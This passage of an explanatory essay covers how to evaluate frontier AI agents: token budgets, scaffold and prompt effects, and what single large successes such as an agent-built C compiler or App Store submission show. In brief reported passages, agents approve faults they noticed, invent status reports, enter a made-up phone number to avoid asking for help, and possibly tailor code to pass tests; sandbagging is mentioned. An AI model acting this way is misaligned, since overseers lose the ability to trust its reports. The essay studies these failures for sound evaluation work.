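A run can also fail because the tester ends it too early. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how much this matters. They gave three versions of Claude Opus and three GPT-5 models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks, all in the same scaffold, and recorded when each success came. When a run grew too long for the model to read at once, the software replaced the older part with a summary that the model wrote.

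Each model made five runs per task under each of two conditions and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In one condition it was told whether each answer was right, and in the other it was told only that the answer had been saved. The researchers added results from AISI's own hacking tests, which covered a partly different set of models.

They then plotted a capability curve, which shows the share of successful runs against the tokens used. A run counts as a success from its first correct answer, even if the model later gives a different one, so the curve never falls. If it is still rising when the token budget runs out, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

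In the hacking tests, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some of those took up to 50 million. With a smaller budget, those tasks would have seemed impossible for every model. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model reached the end with a budget below 30 million tokens.

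A low token limit affects long tasks most. AISI compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed, for 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The number of tokens rose as a power of the human time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Individual tasks vary widely around this trend. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's, but these rise faster than the fitted curve and are only rough orders of magnitude.

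A model's time horizon depends on its token budget. For the best models, AISI's estimate of the 80% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI says the higher figure is uncertain because the longest task in the set takes 12 hours.

Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so the token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a five-month doubling time to about three months. But AISI has used the lower limit to keep results comparable. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* quotes AISI's explanation that without the limit, "success rates are so high that time horizons become impossible to calculate".

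Larger budgets made much less difference on some of the other benchmarks. The table gives the average gain across the six models when McFadyen and colleagues exceeded the budget testers typically use.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised to | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
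| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks already had large budgets, and the experiment less than doubled them. Increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised software results by about 25%, according to AISI. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

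HealthBench is the exception, since a token budget more than 600 times larger hardly changed the score. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. On HealthBench, the models had no tools and nothing to check their answers against. McFadyen and colleagues add that missing medical knowledge, the automatic grader or the scaffold could also have limited the scores.

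Dividing the same number of tokens between ten separate runs and keeping the best answer, instead of using them in one long run, raised the share of HealthBench tasks with a good answer from 50% to 78%. "Good" meant scoring above the median, and a doctor would still have to find the best of the ten answers. On FrontierMath, splitting the tokens raised the average only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did slightly worse than in one long run. Scores that don't improve with longer runs may therefore still improve with more attempts, and vice versa.

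The records of failed runs help explain why extra tokens sometimes make no difference. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, more than nine in ten failed runs ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. On TerminalBench, over a third ended because the model ran out of tokens. A larger budget could help a run succeed if it was still making progress, but a model that keeps repeating itself probably needs a new approach.

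*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) found something similar when agents had to improve other models by training them. On harder tasks, the agents used extra tokens to refine their initial strategy and didn't find a better one.

Some models also get stuck because they get no feedback that their answers are wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 when it wasn't. The effect was smaller in Cuadron and Gupta's programming chains, where telling the model that a request had failed and giving it one chance to repair the code raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. A tester should give such feedback if the model would get it in real use, as it would from a programmer's test suite but not from a patient asking for medical advice.

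### The best of many results

A tester who distrusts single failures will try many setups and keep the best result. This overestimates the model's ability, because part of the best score is luck, as in the earlier example of 20 equally good prompts.

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *The Capability Frontier* by running 21 models on 16 benchmarks, with ten runs per model on each question. They wanted to know how well the models could do together if the best model were always chosen for each question. Taking the highest observed score overstated the answer by 1.2% on average and by up to 8.7%. In their simplest analysis, the error grows slowly with the number of models and halves when the tester makes four times as many runs. A question that every model always gets right or always gets wrong adds no error, which helps keep the average small.

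After correcting for this, Fowler and colleagues found that choosing the best model for each question would remove 54% of the errors made by the best single model. That figure would rise to 82% if someone could also pick the best of ten answers from every model. The paper's subtitle, which says that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance, refers to this second figure.

That figure assumes a free judge that never makes a mistake, so lucky guesses count as successes. On GPQA Diamond, the best single model scored 94%, while a pool of 21 models, with one answer from each and a perfect judge, scored 100%. But if 21 models guessed at random among GPQA's four options, at least one would be right 99.8% of the time. The 82% is more believable for programming problems, where a lucky guess is unlikely and a test suite can do much of the judging.

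If one of 50 runs lands a rocket on the simulated moon, the tester can say that the model is able to do it, despite the 49 failures. But that run doesn't show that its prompt is the one that works, or that the model now lands rockets reliably. Either claim needs new runs with the same prompt, with any failures counted.

### When a failure counts

A failure shows little about a model's ability unless the task is possible and the grading is fair. Cuadron and Gupta kept a chain of requests only if the original developers' code passed all its hidden tests. They also had two models try each request using only its written description. Together, the models solved 78% of the requests, and the experimenters examined the rest for requirements that the tests enforced but the description left out. Nobody can check an unsolved research problem this way, so failing to solve one is weaker evidence about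 the model's ability.

The tester also needs some sign that the setup works. If the model completes a smaller version of the task with the same tools, its failure on the full version is less likely to be due to a broken tool. Partial scores also help explain a failure. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack, and the curves of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both flattened out on it. McFadyen and colleagues suspect that Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had completed most of the steps and had little left to gain. A single pass or fail for the whole attack would not distinguish a model stuck at an early step from one stuck near the end.

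If both conditions hold, a flat capability curve is good evidence that more tokens won't help in that setup. But a curve from one task reveals little. If a model needs 40 million tokens to solve a task, it will fail at 1, 10 and 30 million, so the curve will look flat until just before the model succeeds. Testers therefore need a group of similar tasks, or one task with many steps they can score.

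Judging whether a curve of success rate against token budget is flat also takes many runs. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if its slope over the last doubling of the budget is less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, two successes during that last doubling are enough to change the curve from flat to rising, and with FrontierMath's 12 problems, one is enough. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether more tokens still let a model solve harder tasks.

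Rules that exclude lucky successes can also exclude real but rare ones. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two of five runs. If a model had a one-in-ten chance of solving a task on each run, it would miss that standard about 92% of the time. The rule is sensible for comparing generations of models, but a safety evaluator worried about an attacker who can try a hundred times would also want to know about tasks the model solves only occasionally.

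To support a negative result well, a tester might therefore report that the model failed in all 59 runs of up to 50 million tokens each, although it completed the smaller version every time, and that its performance on similar tasks did not improve beyond 10 million tokens. The result would still apply only to the prompts and scaffolds the tester tried, and only if the model wasn't sandbagging.

Someone who just wants the work done may not need a model that succeeds often. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It usually falls as the token budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. At that price, a model that succeeds 2% of the time costs $500 per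 success, which is cheap if the task would take an expert a week and a computer can check the result. But if an expert has to spend an hour checking each of the 50 attempts, it would be cheaper to have the expert do the task.

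## Whether old prompts and scaffolds hold a new model back

When a new model fails at an ambitious task, the scaffold may have given it too little help or hindered it. Some researchers and developers hold that many abilities appear only inside a good scaffold, so a failure in a plain one means little. Others hold that scaffolds and instructions written for an older model limit a newer one, so a tester should delete them first. There are measurements that support each view.

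### How much a scaffold changes a score

A well-known older example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked part of SWE-bench. Starace writes that Pimpale and colleagues (2025) reported 33% with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation.

Newer models seem to depend less on the scaffold, at least on this benchmark. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the scaffold, and a narrower range of 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Part of the narrowing occurs because a model that already solves three-quarters of the tasks has less room to improve. But switching from the worst scaffold to the best also removed a smaller share of failures, 16% for the newer models compared with 30% for the older one. The newer range, however, covers fewer scaffolds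 and combines two versions of Opus.

Starace predicted before the GAIA experiment that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. Five models answered the questions in three scaffolds. One was a simple loop of alternating between thinking and acting, another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third made the model write a full plan before it started. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffold, excluding runs spoiled by a software fault.

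| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Among the Claude models, the prediction held only on the easier questions. On the harder ones, Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the plain loop and 84% with the planner, actor and reviewer. Splitting the work among those roles doesn't explain the whole 28-point gap, because the plain loop also had a different web tool. Starace also ran every model with reasoning switched off, which may have made a separate planning step more useful than it would normally be.

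Scaffolds also affect which tasks a model solves. In *ReCreate* (2026), one model worked on the same software problems in five scaffolds. It solved 184 problems in at least one scaffold, 147 in the best one and 52 in all five. A tester who used only the best scaffold would have recorded 37 failures on problems the model could solve. Some of those 37 may be due to luck, since five runs in a single scaffold would together also solve more problems than any one run.

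For recent coding agents, changing the scaffold can affect token use far more than the score. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that it moved a model's pass rate by at most 8 points, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. But the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. If a tester set a tight token budget, a model would therefore score lower with the scaffolds that use more tokens.

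The largest effect comes from a developer measuring its own product. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% inside the developer's scaffold and 30.16% without it. Engineers who know what kind of puzzle is coming can build part of the solution into the scaffold, so a score like this reflects their work as well as the model's ability.

### One agent or three

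*Harness design for long-running application development*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, describes two runs of a much bigger task. An engineer gave Claude Opus 4.5 a one-sentence request for a program in which people can make and play retro video games. In one run, a single agent did everything. In the other, a planner expanded the sentence into a specification with 16 features, and a builder worked through it in ten stages. After each stage, an evaluator clicked through the running program and sent back whatever didn't work.

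| | Single agent | Planner, builder and evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Result | Looked right, but the game didn't respond to the controls | Playable, with rough physics and a wall the player couldn't get past |

The larger scaffold clearly produced the better program, but it also cost 22 times as much. The engineer doesn't report how a single agent would have done with $200, either in one long run or as the best of 22 short ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the three roles from the effect of the extra computing. The comparison also rests on one run of each kind, which the engineer judged personally.

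The logs are better evidence that the evaluator helped. For example, the evaluator found that a tool for filling a rectangle placed tiles only where the user began and ended the drag. In early runs, though, Claude noticed real faults, decided they didn't matter much and approved the work. The engineer needed several rounds of prompt changes to correct this. A tester who had tried only the early version might have concluded that an evaluator adds nothing.

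### Parts that a newer model doesn't need

The same engineer argues that each part of a scaffold reflects an assumption that the model can't do something alone. That assumption may have been wrong from the start, or it may no longer be true of a newer model.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to stop work too early when it neared the limit of its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. So Anthropic's engineers made the scaffold clear the window from time to time and start a fresh agent with handover notes. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Opus 4.5 no longer stopped early, so the resets had become "dead weight".

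When Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5, the engineer removed the division into stages and had the evaluator check the program only after the builder had finished. The engineer kept the planner because without it the builder started with no specification and produced a program with fewer features. The new version built a music production program in 3 hours 50 minutes for $124.70, and the builder worked for over two hours before the first check. The evaluator still found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record anything. Its three checks cost $10.39, and the builder's repairs afterwards cost $43. The $124.70 total is lower than the $200 for the game maker, but the program and the model were both different, so the difference doesn't measure how much the simpler scaffold saved.

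A part that no longer helps wastes time and money, but it doesn't necessarily make the result worse. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that such parts can also limit a model's performance. It gives no figure for the resets. Its best evidence is from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Opus 4.6 scored 45.3% when it had to read everything its tools returned, and 61.6% when it could write code to filter their output first. The older design did hold the model back, but the remedy was to add the ability to run code, so the result can also be read as evidence that good scaffolds help.

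Some scaffold parts become more useful as models improve. On BrowseComp, Anthropic let models summarise their earlier work when the context window filled up. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% whatever its budget for this, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same setup. A tester who had tried summaries on Sonnet 4.5 would reasonably have dropped them, and would then have underestimated both later models. Similarly, in the card game Slay the Spire, Anthropic found that a file for keeping notes improved Fable 5's play three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. A tester's record of which scaffold parts don't help therefore goes out of date, as does a record of failed tasks.

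### The Prompting Inversion

Instructions can go out of date too. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, Khan (2025) tested three prompts on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. The first was the question alone, and the second added a request to think step by step. The third told the model to act as a pure mathematical reasoning engine, use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, and avoid outside common sense.

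| Prompt | GPT-4o mini, 100 problems | GPT-4o, 100 problems | GPT-5, 100 problems | GPT-5, 1,317 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 86% | 88% | 97% | 94.00% |
| Step by step | 91% | 93% | 99% | 96.36% |
| Rules | 93% | 97% | 97% | 94.00% |

Khan calls the reversal between GPT-4o and GPT-5 the "Prompting Inversion". In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests don't come. GPT-4o allowed for the missing guests twice when it had only the step-by-step request. The rules prevented this error but made GPT-5 too literal. When a problem said a lemonade seller charged "the same price" on the second day, GPT-5 answered that it couldn't tell whether this meant the price per cup or the day's total.

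The evidence that the rules hurt GPT-5 is stronger than the evidence that they helped GPT-4o. The rules' lead on GPT-4o comes from four problems, and if the two prompts were equally good, all four would favour the same one about one time in eight. With the rules, GPT-5 got 31 fewer of the 1,317 problems right, which is hard to attribute to chance. Khan ran each prompt once per problem, on one benchmark and one company's models.

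GPT-5 also scored no lower with the rules than with the bare question, but replacing the rules with a simple request to think step by step would have raised its score by more than two points. Banning common sense was always a poor rule for problems about lemonade and gift bags, and it may do more harm now because newer models follow instructions more exactly.

Anthropic gives related advice in its guide to Fable 5. It says that skills (files of instructions an agent loads for a particular kind of task) written for earlier models are "often too prescriptive" and can make the output worse, and it suggests removing them if the model does better by default. It also advises developers to:

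- delete requests to write out the model's reasoning, which can pass the work to an older model
- hide any countdown of remaining tokens, which occasionally leads the model to cut its work short
- replace long lists of cases with one brief instruction.

The later guide to Fable 5.1 also lists prompt lines such as an instruction to hold all findings until the final response. Developers wrote these lines because earlier models reported too often, but Fable 5.1 already reports less.

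Neither guide gives scores with and without the old instructions. Anthropic recommends deleting old instructions, but the Fable 5 guide also supplies more than a dozen new ones to paste in. Anthropic reports that one of these, which tells the model to check each progress claim against its tool results, nearly eliminated invented status reports in the company's tests.

### Claude playing Pokémon

Claude Plays Pokémon is a public livestream in which successive Claude models have played Pokémon Red. David Hershey of Anthropic, who runs it, gave the early models a good deal of help, including information read from the game's memory, a navigation tool, and a second copy of Claude that criticised the first. According to harness notes quoted by Levine, the navigation tool for Opus 4.5 avoided floor tiles that spin or teleport the player, because the model couldn't recognise them.

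Even so, Opus 4.5 was stuck after 230,000 steps on the boulder puzzles in Victory Road, near the end of the game, according to *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up*. Opus 4.6 reached the puzzles in about 30,000 steps and got stuck there too. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* attributes this to poor vision, since the model couldn't make out the floor switches where the boulders belong. A commenter who had watched the run disagreed, saying the model could see the switches but dismissed them as decoration.

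Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. By then Hershey had added a zoom tool and a way to store screenshots, allowed more button presses per turn, and removed the critic and some visual hints. The zoom tool was probably meant for the switches, but Opus 4.7 could see them without it. Nobody knows how the older models would have done in the new scaffold, so the runs don't show how much of the progress came from the model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had finished the sister game, Pokémon Blue, a year earlier with a stronger scaffold, which suggests that a weaker model can finish with enough help.

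In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, in a minimal scaffold that showed it only screenshots. Earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even with helpful tools. The announcement left out the number of attempts, the cost and the code, so qingze built a similar scaffold of about 800 lines and reported the results in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. The model received screenshots, pressed buttons, and kept its own notes and summaries. Fable 5 won the first of the game's eight badges in 1,785 turns, for $65.40.

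Fable 5 may have needed so little help partly because it knew the game from its training text, although the prompt told it to ignore such knowledge. In the logs, it wrote that it would have to collect an item called Oak's Parcel, 141 turns before the game handed it over. qingze, in *The Brave Wanderer*, then gave it an unfamiliar fan-made Pokémon game under the same rules. In the same 2,000 turns, it got about a third as far and cost 54% more, though the new game also had a harder maze. The model may have remembered some of what the navigation tool used to provide in the familiar game, so such a tool might still help a great deal on a game it doesn't know.

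Fable 5's run shows that it didn't need the old scaffold. To show that the old scaffold would have held it back, someone would have to run Fable 5 in that scaffold too and see it do worse.

### The removal test

Testers can find which parts of a scaffold still help by removing them one at a time. Anthropic's engineer first cut the game-making scaffold drastically, got worse results, and couldn't tell which missing part had caused the decline. Removing single parts and reviewing the result each time worked better.

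The tester runs the complete scaffold with the new model on a set of tasks, several times each. They then remove one part, keep the model, tasks, effort setting and token budget the same, and run everything again. If the results are no worse, the tester leaves the part out and tries removing the next one. Otherwise, they put it back. At the end, the tester compares the reduced scaffold with the original on fresh tasks, in case the earlier results were due to luck.

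Testers should remove the parts in sequence because some can do the same job. Suppose a scaffold has a notes file and automatic summaries. Removing either alone may change nothing, since the other still preserves the earlier work. A tester who removed each separately from the full scaffold, found both unnecessary and then deleted both would leave the model with no record of its earlier work.

Small losses from part of a scaffold are easy to miss. *Harness Engineering* (2026) cites an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which tools raised an agent's score by 3.3 points, long-term memory raised it by 5.6, and the system prompt (the standing instructions) lowered it by 2.3. If removing a part changes the outcome on one task in ten, a tester needs nearly 900 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point loss. Running that many $200 builds would be too expensive, so testers have to read the logs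 instead and see whether the evaluator caught anything the builder had missed.

Showing that part of a prompt or scaffold has gone out of date requires testing it on the older model as well as the new one. If it helps the old model and hurts the new one, it suited the old model's weaknesses. If it hurts both, it was a mistake from the beginning. Khan's experiment comes closest to this design.

### How far the claims conflict

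Much of the disagreement arises because different parts of the scaffold have different effects. Tools, records of earlier work and independent checks provide things a model can't get just by reasoning better, and several of them have helped newer models more than older ones. Rules about method, fixed stages and forced resets take decisions away from the model, so they are more likely to hold it back as its judgement improves. The planner is an exception, because it also makes decisions for the builder but still helped Opus 4.6.

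Researchers disagree about whether scaffolds will matter less as models improve. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) hypothesises that training now teaches models to do what scaffolds used to do for them, such as recovering from a failed step or deciding when a result is good enough. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) considered a similar idea, that a capable model could build its own procedures and wouldn't need specialised software, but agents with specialised scaffolds still outperformed general ones using the same model.

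Task difficulty may explain both results. The scaffold changed Opus 4.7's score by 3 points on GAIA's easier questions and by 28 on the harder ones. Anthropic's engineer found that the evaluator was worth its cost only on tasks the model could not do reliably alone. If this holds generally, scaffold effects will shrink on any fixed benchmark as models improve, then reappear on the harder benchmark that replaces it. They would also be large on the most ambitious projects, which testers choose because they are near or beyond the limit of what a model can do.

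Someone trying such a project on a new model should therefore leave out the old instructions but provide good tools, a place for notes and a way to check the work. If the model fails, one more run in the old scaffold is worth trying, in case the scaffold still helps.

### Comparing models in one scaffold

The same scaffold may suit some models better than others. *SciWorkBench* (2026) tested four models on scientific work in both Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and neither scaffold was consistently better. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 in one scaffold, tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in another and came last in a third. That comparison used only 15 tasks, so a single task could change the order.

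Large differences between models usually survive a change of scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that, in the same scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49.0% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and Opus 4 solved 73.2%. That 24-point gain is somewhat larger than the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst and best scaffolds in the survey. Small differences are less likely to survive. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* notes that six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold, while Opus 4.5 alone gained 9.5 points, about twice that spread, in Claude Code.

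Suppose model A scores 64% and model B 60% in a plain common scaffold, but A reaches 66% and B 70% in the best scaffold known for each. A is the better choice for someone who will use the plain scaffold, but B is more capable at its best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends running the same models in several scaffolds and reporting how much the conclusions change. If A leads in all of them, its lead probably comes from the model rather than the scaffold. A company that has already chosen its software can test each model in that software.

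Comparing models at their best also requires putting similar effort into each one's scaffold, which testers don't always manage. According to Starace, METR's researchers spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in their time-horizon paper, and did less for the others. Some of the difference between those two models and the rest may therefore come from the tuning.

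## What one successful project shows

Testers who find a scaffold that suits a new model may get the model to finish a project that would take a skilled person months. They usually have only one such success, because a second attempt would cost about as much as the first. In early 2026, agents wrote a C compiler and a web browser this way. Programmers disagreed sharply about what the two projects proved, even though anyone could download the code and run it.

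### The C compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C. The goal was to compile the Linux kernel, which is the core of the Linux operating system and an exceptionally complex C program.

Each copy worked in its own isolated environment without internet access. A short script started a new session whenever one ended. The agents had no manager, so each claimed a task by writing a file to a shared folder, did the work and merged its code with the other agents' code. Carlini specified parts of the design but left the details to the agents, and spent most of the effort on tests they could use to check their progress.

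Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. Their compiler is about 100,000 lines long. Carlini reports that it can build a working Linux kernel for three families of processors and compile the database PostgreSQL, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom. It also passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including a demanding one written for the open-source compiler GCC.

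By then, progress had nearly stopped. New features and fixes frequently broke something that had worked before, and Carlini tried hard to fix the remaining faults but only partly succeeded. For example, PCs start up in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux limits the code that runs in it to 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it relies on GCC for that code.

Kapoor and colleagues list this as a ceiling at around 100,000 lines. That is the size at which one project became hard to extend under one set of tests, and other projects may stall at smaller or larger sizes. The agents that wrote the browser produced over a million lines, though to a lower standard.

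Carlini had given the same project to earlier Claude models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. These failures make the later success more informative because they show roughly when the ability appeared. They would be stronger evidence if Carlini had said whether the older models also had 16 agents and a similar budget.

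### The dispute over its quality

Within hours of the release, a user reported that the compiler failed on the example in its own instructions, a program that prints a greeting. According to *CCC vs GCC* (2026), an independent comparison, the compiler wasn't looking in the right folders for two standard files.

The same comparison included an attempt to build the Linux kernel. Claude's compiler handled all 2,844 C files without an error, but the linker, which joins the compiled files into one program, then reported more than 40,000 errors. Carlini's demonstration had used GCC's assembler and linker for the final stages, which may explain the different result. Claude's compiler also built a version of SQLite, a small database, that answered every test query correctly but took over two hours, compared with about ten seconds for the same code compiled by GCC without optimisation.

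Randomly generated programs exposed errors that the ready-made test suites had missed. A user reported that the compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one generator and 5 of 101 from another. Regehr (2026), whose research group wrote both generators, then looked for more such errors and passed each one to OpenAI's Codex to repair. After 11 repairs, about 200,000 new programs from each generator revealed no further mistranslations. The error rate on such programs is therefore probably below 1 in 60,000, but the generators use only part of the C language.

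Regehr's result is relevant to a criticism from Chris Lattner, who built Clang, another widely used compiler. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) calls the work real progress and a "competent textbook implementation", but found design choices that seemed aimed at passing the tests. Lattner therefore expected the compiler to handle other code badly. It did at first, but the faults Regehr found were simple enough for another AI model to fix without guidance. Small fixes wouldn't have been enough if the design had been too specialised for the tests.

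Regehr thinks many programmers couldn't write such a capable compiler in six months, but also says people who work on production compilers wouldn't consider it even a useful prototype. Both judgements can be right, since a compiler can show what agents are now able to build without being one that anyone should use.

### Cursor's browser

Cursor, the company whose coding agent Schmidt evaluates, announced its browser in January 2026. Planning agents divided up the work, other agents wrote the code, and a judge decided after each round whether the project was finished. The engineer in charge said in an interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak. Once a run had begun, people could stop it but not steer it. The longest run lasted about a week.

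The project's cost is unclear. Kapoor and colleagues list about 3 billion tokens and a cost of $10,000 to $50,000, but Cursor's announcement, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, mentions trillions of tokens.

The project drew over 6 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Two days after the announcement, a programmer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to build the browser and got 34 errors. As embedding-shapes (2026) reports in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, none of the last 100 saved versions compiled cleanly, and Cursor had published no instructions for running any of them.

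Lin explains that the system deliberately tolerated small errors because making every change perfect would have held up the other agents. Cursor soon added instructions, and Willison got the browser to run. It displayed Google's home page and Willison's own site legibly, but with obvious flaws such as a huge plus sign next to the search button. The agents had switched off JavaScript, which makes web pages interactive, because their own version wasn't finished. They had also used an outside library for part of the page layout. The browser was supposed to be written from scratch, but Lin had never told the agents which parts to write themselves.

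embedding-shapes responded with a rival experiment. One person directing one agent for three days produced a browser of 20,000 lines that displays formatted web pages, which Willison (2026) found really impressive. Cursor's success therefore shows that a swarm of agents can build a rough browser, but gives no reason to think that the task needs a swarm.

### A kernel from Fable 5

Newer models have done similar projects much faster. *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* describes how Claude Fable 5 wrote a minimal kernel modelled on the one in Windows. After 38 minutes, the kernel started up and passed its built-in tests, but it could not yet load or run programs, which is most of what people want a kernel for. Fable 5 later needed another 13 minutes to fix a fault in the test software that appeared only in an interactive terminal.

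The account states these limits, but a reader who sees only the title could easily expect a replacement for Windows. The 38 minutes are also hard to compare with Carlini's two weeks, because the kernel only had to pass its own tests, while the compiler had to handle large programs that other people had written.

### An iPhone app

The first experiment in CRUX, a project that Kapoor and colleagues set up to run open-world evaluations regularly, is a better-documented success. It tested whether an agent could get an app into Apple's App Store. Writing a simple app was the easy part, but the agent also had to deal with security certificates, publish a privacy policy, prepare pictures for the store, fill in Apple's forms and respond to the reviewers.

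The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It had its own virtual Mac and accounts for email, code storage and Apple's developer service. Kapoor and colleagues spent about eight hours and $50 on the setup, and did two trial runs that stopped before submission. They would count the experiment as a success if Apple published the app, and they recorded how often the agent needed help.

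The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, completed the paperwork and submitted everything in about 45 minutes, for $25. Apple took ten days to approve it. During that time the agent checked for news every five minutes, which cost about $975. Without being told to save money, it began passing these checks to helper agents and keeping shorter notes, which reduced the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

People stepped in five times. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of these interventions to Apple's rules or to their own setup. Apple prevents software from approving certain security prompts, so a person had to approve them and help with logging in. Someone also had to restart OpenClaw after a crash and approve the final release.

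They consider only the fifth avoidable. The agent couldn't find login details it had received earlier and asked for help. A team member suggested reusing them, and the agent then found a stored access key that let it continue without logging in. Kapoor and colleagues consider this a failure of memory, since the agent could do the task once prompted. But an agent working alone for ten days has to keep track of such details, and without a reply it might never have noticed Apple's decision.

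A second mistake appeared in the logs. The agent had entered a made-up phone number, one reserved for fiction, in Apple's form, and nobody noticed until later. To measure its independence, Kapoor and colleagues had told the agent that they would judge it on unnecessary requests for help, and they suspect this may have encouraged it to invent the number.

The finished app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its picture in the App Store has visible formatting errors. Apple still approved it without objections, so the experiment couldn't show how the agent would have handled a rejection.

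### What one success supports

If an agent completes a project on its only attempt, the result is compatible, at the 95% level, with any success rate from 5% to 100%. With a rate below 5%, the chance of that success would have been less than one in twenty. After n successes in n attempts, the lower limit is 0.05^(1/n).

| Successes in a row | Lowest success rate still compatible at the 95% level |
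|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 59 | 95% |

Two more compilers would have cost Carlini about $40,000 and, if both had worked, would have raised the limit only to 37%.

The success rate makes a large difference to someone who wants to use the agent. If every attempt works, a compiler costs $20,000. At a success rate of 5%, it costs $400,000 on average, and someone also has to recognise the attempts that failed. At the same two rates, each successful app submission costs $25 or $500, excluding the cost of waiting for Apple. A spammer might accept even $500, which is why Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple after one success.

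A single success is strong evidence that the task is possible, because a model can't produce a working compiler by a lucky guess, as it could the answer to a multiple-choice question. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps and fails if the agent gets any step wrong and doesn't repair it. Even if only 5% of attempts succeed, the agent must complete each step correctly, or repair it, about 99.7% of the time on average. The log of one long project can therefore contain good evidence that an agent does small tasks reliably, even though the project counts as only one attempt.

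These calculations apply to new attempts at the same project in the same setup. They don't show that the agent could write a compiler for another language or get a banking app past Apple's reviewers. They also assume that the agent did the work, that the work passed a fair test, and that the tester would have reported a failure.

### Help from people

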